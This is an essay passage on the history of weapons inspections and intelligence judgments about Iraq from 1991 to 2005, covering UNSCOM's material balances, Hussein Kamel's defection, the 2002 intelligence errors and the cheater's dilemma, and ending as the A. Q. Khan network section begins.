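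In the nuclear case, the IAEA's inspectors had never entered the relevant buildings before 1991. UNSCOM's inspectors did enter Al Hakam and Al Dawrah, which Iraq had listed, but still could not establish what had happened there. Foreign intelligence did not help with either plant. Governments sent UNSCOM to several other suspected biological sites, but none turned out to have been part of the program.

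### The secret destruction of 1991

At the end of June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed trucks carrying Iraq's hidden uranium-enrichment equipment. Two days later Iraq formed a high-level committee, chaired by Aziz, to decide what to do with the weapons and materials it had kept back. According to the briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the committee decided to admit the nuclear program and to destroy much of the rest in secret.

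Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. Iraqi units instead blew up and buried missiles, warheads and bombs on their own in the summer and autumn of 1991. Iraq did not admit this until March 1992, after UNSCOM said it had evidence of undeclared weapons. Iraq claimed to have kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

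The destruction removed weapons that inspectors might have found, along with the best evidence that the weapons were gone. An inspector who could not find a bomb in 1992 had to decide whether Iraq had blown it up without a record or hidden it. Even when Iraq had destroyed the bomb, it could no longer easily prove that it had.

Iraqi officials made matters worse by lying about the destruction they had carried out. In April 1992 they showed inspectors what they said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads. The inspectors counted 43 nosecones, which roughly matched the claim. Iraq later admitted that it had planted about 25 of them, so an accurate count had confirmed a staged total. Only 20 of the 45 warheads had been chemical. The other 25 were biological, and Iraq was not yet ready to reveal that it had any.

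Iraq hid some of the material it said it had destroyed. In July 1991 an officer of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam Hussein, received a shipment of missile parts and production tools. On his superiors' orders, he hid it at his villa near Baghdad until the Guard collected it the following March. Iraq said that ten vehicles had carried parts from the same project to a dry riverbed called Al Alam for demolition. UNSCOM found more than 100 vehicles there in overhead photographs taken at the time, and Iraq never explained the additional ones.

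#### Accounting for what was left

UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's weapons with material balances, and for some weapons it nearly succeeded. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from a single supplier, which confirmed the deliveries and provided serial numbers. Iraq declared that it had used up 8 before 1980, fired 516 in the war with Iran, spent 69 on tests and fired 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM watched the destruction of another 48, and Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the remaining 85. Inspectors dug up the remains of these missiles and identified engines from 83 of them, so they could effectively account for 817 of the 819.

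The other balances were weaker. Iraq could not document the destruction of more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant, and inspectors found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas after the Gulf War and that the gas would have decayed anyway. Inspectors then found a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and tests in 1998 showed that the gas was still at least 94 per cent pure.

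The starting totals could also be wrong. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document recording how many chemical bombs the country had used in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it from her and kept it. Its figure was about 6,000 lower than the one Iraq had declared. Iraq might therefore have had up to 6,000 more bombs left after the war with Iran than UNSCOM had assumed, or one of the two figures might have come from careless bookkeeping. UNSCOM acknowledged that many of its balances depended on totals declared by Iraq, which it had not always been able to check.

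### The missing growth medium

Despite its suspicions about Al Hakam, UNSCOM came close to accepting Iraq's account of its biological work. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, describes a report from around the spring of 1994 that concluded UNSCOM already knew all there was to know, and that any new information would probably concern only technical omissions.

That autumn UNSCOM reviewed everything it had on the program and tried to draw up a material balance of equipment and complex growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Former suppliers provided information about their sales (United Nations, 2003), so the inspectors had an import figure that did not depend on Iraq's honesty.

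UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), published in April, compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with its hospitals' use. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes, which Iraq said was all for diagnostic tests in hospitals. Yet by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year of all such media from 1987 to 1994, or less than 1.6 tonnes in total.

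| Growth medium | Tonnes (approximate) |
|---|---:|
| Imported in 1988 | 39 |
| Found in storage | − 22 |
| Missing | 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used, 1987–1994 | − 1.6 |
| Still unexplained | 15.4 |

The last two lines favor Iraq because they count all hospital use against this shipment, even use in the year before it arrived. At 200 kilograms a year, the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted 85 years, but the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

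Iraqi officials said that the purchasing agency had ordered far too much bacterial growth medium by mistake and had sent 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in 1989. They said rioters had then destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, in the uprisings after the Gulf War. In February 1995, UN officials told reporters that Iraq's explanations were "lame" and "a joke", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*.

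UNSCOM rejected the story because it did not fit the pattern of purchases. Medium spoils soon after its package is opened, so hospitals buy it in packets of a kilogram or less, but this shipment had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and left out the kinds that hospitals used most. The agency bought more in 1989 and 1990, which undermined the claim of a single mistake. Meanwhile, the Health Ministry kept placing its usual small orders, including one for kilogram quantities of two media only months after the agency had imported more than two tonnes of the same media.

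Iraq's account of how the growth medium was distributed was just as odd. Iraq said that it had gone only to hospitals in regions that had riots, and not to places such as Baghdad. Iraq did not resupply the hospitals that had supposedly lost their stocks in the riots, although 22 tonnes were still available. It produced delivery records, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM later learned that officials had used forged import papers to move the remaining medium to a Health Ministry company in June 1991. In 1992 they had asked regional health departments to sign false receipts for the missing medium.

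#### What the remainder showed

Published totals for the medium differ. The Los Angeles Times reported 33 tonnes two months before UNSCOM's report. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, puts imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes, of which 22 were found and 20 were missing. The 42-tonne figure may include purchases from 1989 and 1990, since UNSCOM's 39 tonnes covers only one agency's imports in 1988. By any of these totals, the missing amount is far more than the hospitals could have used.

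A gap in a material balance does not by itself prove that a country grew germs for weapons. Iraq might have lost the growth medium, sold it or let it spoil. UNSCOM wrote only that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought such materials and used part of them to make biological agents.

O'Neill's formula helps explain why this was much stronger evidence than a routine nuclear safeguards report. In an example with invented figures, an analyst puts the chance of a secret production program at 30 per cent. A country with such a program would leave a gap and a set of excuses like these 80 per cent of the time, and an innocent country only 5 per cent. The analyst should then raise the estimate to 87 per cent, whereas a successful safeguards visit before 1991 would have left it at 30.

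The balance could not show which agents Iraq had made, in what quantities, or whether it had put them into weapons. The inspectors needed records, samples or a confession to establish those facts.

### The admission of July 1, 1995

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its findings in February 1995, and Iraq denied them all. In March Iraq submitted another declaration describing a ten-person research project. In April it threatened to stop cooperating on biology unless UNSCOM told the Security Council that the missile and chemical investigations were finished.

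Iraq wanted the Council to lift the ban on its oil exports, and it used information about its biological program to bargain for this. The briefing reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes an implicit deal in which Aziz would supply some facts about the program if UNSCOM's June report was positive enough.

On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had made biological agents in bulk, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. It acknowledged making two agents at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. Later that month it threatened to end all cooperation on August 31 unless the UN Security Council made progress toward lifting sanctions.

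Iraq followed the admission with a written declaration on August 4. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* explains that the inspectors suspected Iraq had adjusted its production figures to fit the missing growth medium. Any material balance has this weakness if the inspected state has seen it, because once Iraq knew how much medium was unaccounted for, it could invent a production history to match. To test that history, the inspectors needed evidence that Iraq did not know they had.

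### Hussein Kamel's defection

On August 8, 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq had to assume that he would tell the inspectors everything. On August 17 it withdrew the declaration it had submitted less than two weeks earlier. It now admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them in the Gulf War, that it had worked on more agents, and that it had used other sites, including the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah. Iraq listed 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs, and said it had destroyed them all in 1991.

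Iraqi officials also led the inspectors to a chicken farm belonging to Kamel, where they handed over about 150 crates of documents and blamed him for hiding them. UNSCOM did not believe that one man had run the whole deception, because the documents included the April 1991 instructions from the high-level committee. It also concluded that someone had selected the papers before the handover and left out whole categories. The biology papers were disappointing, and the Iraqis never produced the more important ones that they said Kamel had collected.

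#### Before and after the defection

Iraq admitted bulk production of biological agents more than five weeks before Kamel's flight, which often gets the credit for exposing the program. It is less clear how much more the inspectors had established. In an October 1996 report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, written after Iraq had confessed, UNSCOM said that its earlier review had led to an "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons. UNSCOM's April 1995 report was much more cautious, and UNMOVIC's history says that the evidence by then suggested bulk production and only "possibly" weapons. The wording of the April 1995 report is the better guide to what UNSCOM could prove at the time.

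| | Before August 8, 1995 | After the defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological agents** | Bulk production inferred from the medium; Iraq admitted to two agents at Al Hakam | More agents and two more production plants |
| **Biological weapons** | Suspected, but Iraq denied having any | Iraq declared 25 warheads and 157 bombs |
| **Missiles** | Most known missiles and equipment accounted for | Secret work that had continued under UNSCOM's monitoring |
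| **Nuclear weapons** | Enrichment and weapon design known | The "crash program" to use reactor fuel |
| **Documents** | Iraq said it had destroyed them | About 150 crates from the farm |

The missile discoveries were especially embarrassing for UNSCOM, which had reported in April 1995 that Iraq was cooperating fully with monitoring and that the accounting for past missile programs was essentially complete. It now learned that in 1993 and 1994 Iraqi engineers had secretly tried to copy guidance instruments for banned missiles, using staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring. In October, UNSCOM (1995) told the Council that it had to revise some of its earlier assessments.

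#### Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone

In Amman, Kamel met Ekéus, two other UN and IAEA officials and an interpreter. Tucker repeats a German magazine's account that Kamel recognized the interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to speak in front of him.

Kamel told the officials that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons. He said the long-range missiles were gone too, but that Iraq had dismantled and hidden two launchers. He also described a nuclear project he thought the inspectors did not know about.

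Kamel had run the programs and had little obvious reason to protect Saddam after fleeing. He also went beyond the official account by mentioning the launchers and the nuclear project. But he had spent years deceiving the same inspectors. His main claim, that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, matched what the Iraqi government was saying, and because the destruction had been secret, nobody could produce records to confirm it. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days, so the inspectors could not question him again.

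His defection gave UNSCOM strong evidence that Iraq had lied, and the inspectors acted mainly on that. It also gave them evidence that Iraq had disarmed, but this was much weaker. UNMOVIC later judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991, and American searchers reached the same conclusion after the 2003 invasion.

### The search for the concealment system

After 1995, UNSCOM no longer took Iraqi declarations at face value. It began to investigate the people who had organized the concealment, reasoning that they would know what was still hidden. According to UNSCOM, a small committee under Saddam's presidential secretary directed the concealment, and the security services and the Special Republican Guard carried it out.

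The inspectors tried to enter the offices and barracks of the organizations that protected Saddam. In March 1996, guards held a team outside the Irrigation Ministry for 18 hours. When the inspectors got in, they found an incinerator burning. "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out," Iraq's UN ambassador said. After further standoffs in June, Ekéus and Aziz agreed that inspectors could enter any site but would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, according to the Washington Institute.

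Iraq continued to obstruct the searches. The Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM's complaint that inspectors regularly met "missing files, cleansed rooms, purged computers". Inspectors also saw convoys leave as they approached, which they took as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons. They may have been right, but Saddam had survived coup attempts, and his guards had reason to hide his movements, communications and files from foreigners even if they had no weapons to hide.

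#### The spying charge

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying for the United States. In January 1999, after inspections had ended, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to listen to Iraqi communications. In March the Post reported that American agencies had also placed their own equipment and agents among the inspection teams without UNSCOM's knowledge, and had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM with eavesdropping but denied that the aim was to overthrow Saddam. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for any country.

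UNSCOM depended on governments for most of its inspectors and much of its information, including the American U-2 photographs. The inspectors were supposed to take no instructions from their governments, but Tucker thought that national interests influenced many of them, perhaps without their realizing it.

It was also hard to separate intelligence about Iraq's weapons from intelligence about Saddam's whereabouts. A recording of his bodyguards arranging to move a truck might lead inspectors to a hidden missile, but it might equally help someone find him. The United States wanted both kinds, since it had backed an attempt to overthrow him that Iraq crushed in March 1995, according to a memoir by the American official Richard Haass that the Iraq Inquiry quotes. An honest inspector could therefore help an American operation without knowing it.

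The affair does not show that UNSCOM's findings were false, because the evidence from supplier records and missing growth medium did not come from bugging Saddam's guards. But it gave Iraq a respectable argument for refusing access, and governments that disliked the inspections a reason to side with Iraq. This was an extreme case of Vaynman and Volpe's point about inspections, because the sites that might have held evidence of weapons also held the secrets the regime depended on to survive.

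### Presidential sites and a divided Council

In the first years, UNSCOM could usually overcome Iraqi resistance because the Security Council supported it and Iraq feared military action. By 1997 that support was weakening. On October 23 the Council adopted Resolution 1134, which criticized Iraq and threatened travel bans on officials who obstructed inspectors. Five members abstained, including three that had vetoes, Russia, France and China.

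Six days later Iraq announced new conditions on inspections, which UNSCOM (1998) called unacceptable. Iraq demanded that the American inspectors leave, and expelled them in November. Russian diplomacy got the teams back in, but a dispute soon followed over presidential sites, the large compounds of palaces, offices and guesthouses that Iraq had declared off limits.

In February 1998, as the United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz. It let inspectors enter eight presidential sites under special procedures, accompanied by senior diplomats. The agreement avoided a war, but it gave Iraq special treatment for the places it most wanted to protect, even though the 1991 exchange of letters had already given inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice. The months of argument had also given Iraq ample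 time to remove anything incriminating.

The Council's members disagreed about sanctions as well as access. Russia and France wanted to ease the sanctions, which were causing great hardship to ordinary Iraqis, and both had business interests in the country. In 1997 the United States had said it did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its banned weapons. In Iklé's terms, a penalty deters cheating only if it depends on the cheating. If Saddam believed that sanctions would continue whatever he did, he had little to gain by complying.

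The experts were less divided than the diplomats. In March 1998, an international panel met in Vienna to assess Iraq's latest biological declaration (UNSCOM, 1998). The panel, which included specialists from Russia, China and France, found the declaration inadequate. Another panel concluded that July that nobody could verify the declaration as a whole. The diplomats therefore disagreed mainly about how to respond to Iraq's failure to account for its past, rather than about whether it had failed.

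### The end of inspections

On August 5, 1998, Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's disarmament inspections but allowed routine monitoring to continue. It said that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM answered, correctly, that the Security Council's resolutions put the burden of disclosure on Iraq, which controlled the records. But if Iraq really had destroyed its weapons without keeping records, it could no longer fully meet that requirement.

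Scott Ritter, the American who had led many of the concealment inspections, resigned later that month. According to a Washington Institute report by Frey, Ritter's reasons included pressure to close investigations early and a lack of consistent American support. His complaint suggests that UNSCOM did not simply do what Washington wanted. The United States had at times found UNSCOM's confrontations with Iraq inconvenient.

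In September the Council unanimously called Iraq's action a "totally unacceptable contravention of its obligations", according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*. On October 31 Iraq stopped cooperating with the monitoring too. It reversed both decisions on November 14, under the threat of American air strikes, and promised full cooperation.

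A month later, Butler told the secretary-general that Iraq had not kept its promise (Butler, *The Iraq Crisis*, 1998). The inspectors left Baghdad, and on December 16 the United States and Britain began four days of missile and air attacks without a new Council resolution. Russia and China condemned the attacks. Iraq then announced that UNSCOM could not return (IPS, *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work*, 1999).

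The attacks in December 1998 ended outsiders' only direct access to Iraq's suspected weapons sites. At its height, UNSCOM's biological monitoring had covered about 80 sites. The most important had cameras, and inspectors living in Baghdad could visit without warning. Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped to run the monitoring, believes that it deterred Iraq from starting again. She was judging her own work, but UNMOVIC also found no evidence that Iraq had resumed biological weapons work after 1991, and thought that inspections and sanctions together might have deterred Iraq from doing so. The inspectors had been much better at watching known equipment than at proving what had happened to the old weapons.

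## The opposite error: judging Iraq to be armed, 1998 to 2005

In November 1990, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The inspections of 1991 showed that it had been much closer. Analysts still remembered this mistake in 2002, when they worried that they "may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". That October they told President George W. Bush that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found that nearly all of this assessment was wrong.

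The quotation comes from the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the fullest public account of the error. Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb led the commission, which Bush had appointed.

### How gaps in the accounts became weapons

After the UN inspectors left in December 1998, the CIA had no agents of its own in Iraq reporting on weapons programs. One senior official told the commission that the agencies were "running on fumes". The agencies based their estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons largely on UNSCOM's accounts of what Iraq had failed to explain.

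In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agent and could make another 200 tonnes from ingredients it had not accounted for. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the agencies, raised the estimate of the stock to at least 100 tonnes, the previous maximum, and possibly 500. For the upper figure, the agencies took into account how much Iraq had held before the Gulf War and how much its weapons could carry. They admitted in the same document that they had "little specific information" about the stock.

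As with the growth medium, the gaps did not show what had happened to the missing material. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991, but analysts judged that much of the missing material was still hidden. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the agencies had also failed to allow for the decay of old weapons and agents.

The 2002 estimate also claimed that Iraq had resumed production and had made much of its stock in the previous year. Analysts based this mainly on satellite pictures of trucks at about 11 sites. Some were tankers of a type Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the guards and freshly graded soil at some sites also looked suspicious. Informants supplied supporting reports, but the agencies rated none of them "highly reliable".

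### The aluminum tubes and Curveball

The nuclear judgment depended heavily on a shipment of high-strength aluminum tubes bound for Iraq, which the agencies learned about in 2001. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought that they suited centrifuges poorly and were probably for artillery rockets. The Army's experts on conventional weapons thought that they suited rockets poorly. But the tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

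The estimate said with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though it was unlikely to have one before 2007. It reported that most agencies agreed, which hid a contradiction between their reasons. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the conclusion.

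American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological weapons program was active and more advanced than before the Gulf War, with factories mounted on vehicles. Nearly all the information about these factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who was handled by a foreign intelligence service. American officials could not question him directly until the spring of 2004, and he turned out to have invented his story. Some CIA officers had doubted him before the war, but their doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council in February 2003.

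The errors also reinforced one another. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stocks, but reports of mobile germ factories helped persuade them that it was hiding a chemical program too. The commission also warned that allied services shared reports without naming their sources, so several governments could unknowingly repeat the same informant's claims and appear to confirm one another.

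### Evidence that counted only one way

The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, given its record. But it objected that analysts came to treat the suspicion as fact and to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. They read contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA told policymakers that this was probably a cover story.

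O'Neill's formula shows the mistake. If finding weapons at a site would raise an analyst's estimate that Iraq is cheating, finding nothing has to lower it, at least a little. In an invented example, an analyst starts out 70 per cent sure that Iraq is cheating, and a search would find weapons 40 per cent of the time if it were and never if it were not. One empty search should lower the estimate to 58 per cent, and five independent ones to 15 per cent.

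An analyst who assumes that Iraq can always clear a site in time will expect an empty search whether Iraq is guilty or innocent, so the analyst's estimate will stay at 70 per cent however many searches find nothing. Iraq had emptied buildings ahead of inspectors before, so analysts had good reason to give each empty search less weight. The searches were also not fully independent, since one leak could spoil several. But past deception could justify only a slower change of mind, not ignoring the searches altogether.

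### The inspectors return

In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, and Iraq let inspectors back in under the threat of war. UNMOVIC, headed by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA again handled nuclear matters. The UN had about 700 sites to examine, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*. Iraq's earlier lies had cost it goodwill among its defenders. Victor Mizin, a former UNSCOM inspector, told the newspaper that Iraq's 1995 confession had made the Russians look "quite stupid", because they had insisted Iraq had no biological weapons.

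Shortly before Iraq submitted a new weapons declaration in December, a Washington Institute commentary predicted that the inspections would probably take years, as they had under Ekéus, and might end without a clear answer.

The inspectors nevertheless tested the main American claims within months. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that documents describing a uranium sale by Niger were not authentic. Blix reported the same day that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile germ factories and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. His inspectors did find that two types of missile violated the 150-kilometer range limit by about 30 kilometers, and they began having them dismantled.

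#### Why the findings did not stop the war

The agencies hardly changed their views while the inspectors were at work, and in January 2003 they repeated the estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Senior officials also trusted defectors more than inspectors. Vice President Dick Cheney said Hussein Kamel's flight showed that much more could be learned from a defection. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) cites a *New York Times* article from early March which reported that the White House saw Blix as more of a dead end than a guide.

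Political scientists disagree about how much the uncertainty mattered. According to *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, Washington demanded incontrovertible proof that Iraq had disarmed, could not get it, and feared that Iraq might build a nuclear weapon before anyone could stop it. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons.

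On either view the inspectors had little chance of changing the decision, but if doubt caused the war, a longer inspection might have helped by reducing that doubt. Inspectors could have done much less if officials had already decided to invade. The political scientist Reid Pauly gathers evidence for this second view in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). In April 2002, seven months before the inspectors returned, Bush told an interviewer, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." By March 2003 he privately held that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

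These remarks do not prove that war was certain by the spring of 2002. The administration still went to the Security Council, and Bush at one point hoped the threat of overthrow would change Saddam's behavior. But the threat was hard to withdraw once he had made it. Pauly writes that Bush's advisers worried about American credibility and the Pentagon wanted any war to begin before the summer heat. This timetable did not allow for the months Blix wanted.

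### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. It could enter any building, read captured files and question prisoners. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the group when it issued its final report in 2004. The report contradicted most of the 2002 estimate.

| | American estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
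|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Program under way again; tubes for centrifuges | No evidence of revival; tubes probably for rockets | Program ended in 1991; tubes best explained by rockets |
| **Chemical** | 100 to 500 tonnes; production resumed | No hidden stockpile found | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| **Biological** | Active program with mobile factories | No evidence of mobile factories | Program abandoned around 1995–96; no mobile factories |
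| **Missiles** | Ranges beyond the UN limit | Two types over the limit | Estimate correct |

The group searched the two depots where the truck movements had looked most suspicious and found no chemical weapons at either. Elsewhere it recovered some chemical weapons, all made before the Gulf War. Its volume *Biological Warfare* (2004) examined two trailers that had seemed to match Curveball's story and concluded that they were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

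The group judged that Saddam intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and it found signs of continuing interest in nuclear weapons. It found no sign of interest in biological weapons at the presidential level from the mid-1990s onward. An intention to start again was a good reason to continue monitoring, but it was not evidence that Iraq had the stocks described in the 2002 estimate.

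The inspectors had also been right to suspect that Iraq was lying. Iraqi officials gave the UN false information about the destruction of biological agents up to the war. One official kept a collection of seed cultures until 2003. The intelligence service had laboratories around Baghdad that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC learned about, and it tested poisons on people until the mid-1990s. The Survey Group found no evidence that any of this belonged to a military program after 1996.

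Even the Survey Group could not fully account for Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq had declared 157 biological bombs, and the group could establish that at least 132 had been destroyed but was not certain what had happened to the other 25. It also lacked a clear account of how Iraq had disposed of its bulk agent. An occupying power with captured archives and the scientists in its custody could not get complete proof, so UNMOVIC could not have supplied it in less than four months.

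### What the analysts had not considered

The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It especially criticized them for not producing a single paper in twelve years on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions or avoid being caught. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been hard to publish the idea even as a "red-team" exercise, in which analysts deliberately argue against the accepted view.

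The commission thought that discussing the possibility would at least have warned policymakers how uncertain the judgment was, though it did not claim that such a paper would have produced the right answer. The estimate contained such warnings, but readers could easily miss them. For example, it stated that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War, but only after saying twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. Its 90-page length also encouraged busy readers to rely on the summary, which had fewer caveats. The president's daily briefings were worse, because their headlines presented claims as certain and repeated reports from one source looked like confirmation.

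Better human sources might not have corrected the estimate. According to Duelfer, only six or seven senior officials probably knew of Saddam's decision to end the programs. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and many commanders apparently still believed that he was keeping some in reserve. A general spying for the CIA could therefore have honestly confirmed the mistaken estimate. Pasechnik could expose the Soviet program because he had helped run it, but few Iraqis could have told the CIA that their country's programs had ended.

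The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and the analysts said it had not. They did acknowledge that the approaching war had influenced them. American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so the analysts leaned toward the worst case, but the estimate did not mention this. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not settle whether they exaggerated it in public.

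### The cheater's dilemma

To explain why Iraq did not do more to prove that the weapons were gone, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraqi leaders had no good choice. Admitting more about the past would confirm that they had been lying and make the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but if they kept denying it, nobody would believe them and the sanctions would remain.

Let *a* be the chance that sanctions end after a full confession and *b* the chance that they end without one. Let *R* be the value of relief, and *C* the extra harm that a confession brings, such as new demands or a pretext for war. Confessing is worthwhile only if

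(*a* − *b*)*R* > *C*.

Inspectors' knowledge affects *C*. Admitting something they can already prove does a government little harm, while revealing something new may do it serious harm. This fits Iraq's habit of confessing only what others had found out. American policy affected *a*. Once Washington had said it did not agree to end sanctions in return for disarmament, a full confession offered hardly any better chance of relief than a partial one, and would still have harmed Iraq.

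Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this reading. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly's chapter on Iraq, quotes Saddam complaining in August 1991 that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In May 1995 Kamel advised Saddam not to admit that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and suggested asking specialists how to "close" the matter of the 17 tonnes of growth medium that UNSCOM could not trace. Three months later Kamel defected, and Iraq revealed much of what it thought he would tell.

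That confession did not help Iraq, because the new disclosures persuaded Western analysts that it was an even better liar than they had thought. UNSCOM had distrusted the handover of documents at Kamel's chicken farm, which the CIA concluded in retrospect had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. A later CIA review, released to the National Security Archive (2012), blamed the agency's analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behavior "through an Iraqi prism".

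Saddam also had trouble making his officials cooperate. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, they continued to act as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. They feared that a disclosure might anger him even if he had authorized it. In a seminar also called *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), Braut-Hegghammer argued that this problem persisted in 2002 and 2003, when new admissions of past deception would also have strengthened the case for war.

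Pauly accepts the dilemma but thinks this version puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, the United States also failed, because it never convinced Saddam that compliance would end the punishment. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. A government that believed this had little reason to put up with inspectors, whether or not it had weapons.

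#### Was Saddam bluffing?

The Iraq Survey Group gave a different explanation. It concluded that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but thought it too dangerous to let Iran see that he had no chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian infantry in the 1980s, and Saddam believed these weapons were essential to the country's security. On this account, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide, because thorough inspections would have exposed its weakness. Saddam gave the FBI a similar explanation after his capture.

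A leader who was bluffing would want his enemies to doubt his denials and would probably discuss the effect on Iran with his advisers, whereas one caught in the cheater's dilemma would try to be believed while admitting as little as possible. Iraq's government insisted for years that the weapons were gone, and in 1998 Saddam told his advisers privately that Iraq had "not even one screw". Pauly found no new evidence of a bluff in the captured records. Saddam also readmitted the inspectors in 2002, and Blix recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them, which a leader trying to preserve doubt would have been unlikely to encourage.

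This evidence favors the cheater's dilemma, especially for the 1990s, but it does not rule out the bluff. Saddam confided in very few people, and he may not have discussed his most sensitive calculations on tape. He may also have seen some benefit in Iran's uncertainty without planning it. His boasting did mislead his own generals. But his statements as a prisoner are weak evidence of his earlier motives, because fear of Iran was a more dignified explanation than fear of admitting that he had lied.

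## How the Khan network sold nuclear technology, 1972 to 2003

The Soviet and Iraqi governments ran their own weapons programs and hid them from other governments. Abdul Qadeer Khan's business is harder to classify because he ran a state laboratory in Pakistan but sold its technology through private engineers, traders and workshops in a dozen other countries.

### The Dutch designs

Khan was born in Bhopal, in British India, in 1936. He moved to Pakistan in 1952 and later studied metallurgy in Europe. In May 1972 he took a job with FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. Urenco enriched uranium for power stations with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can also enrich it for bombs.

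*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) records that Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo without clearance within a week of starting work. In late 1974, staff there asked him to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch and left him alone with them for 16 days. The plant had strict security rules, but its staff were relaxed about them, according to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft 2007), a report for Norway's defense research institute.

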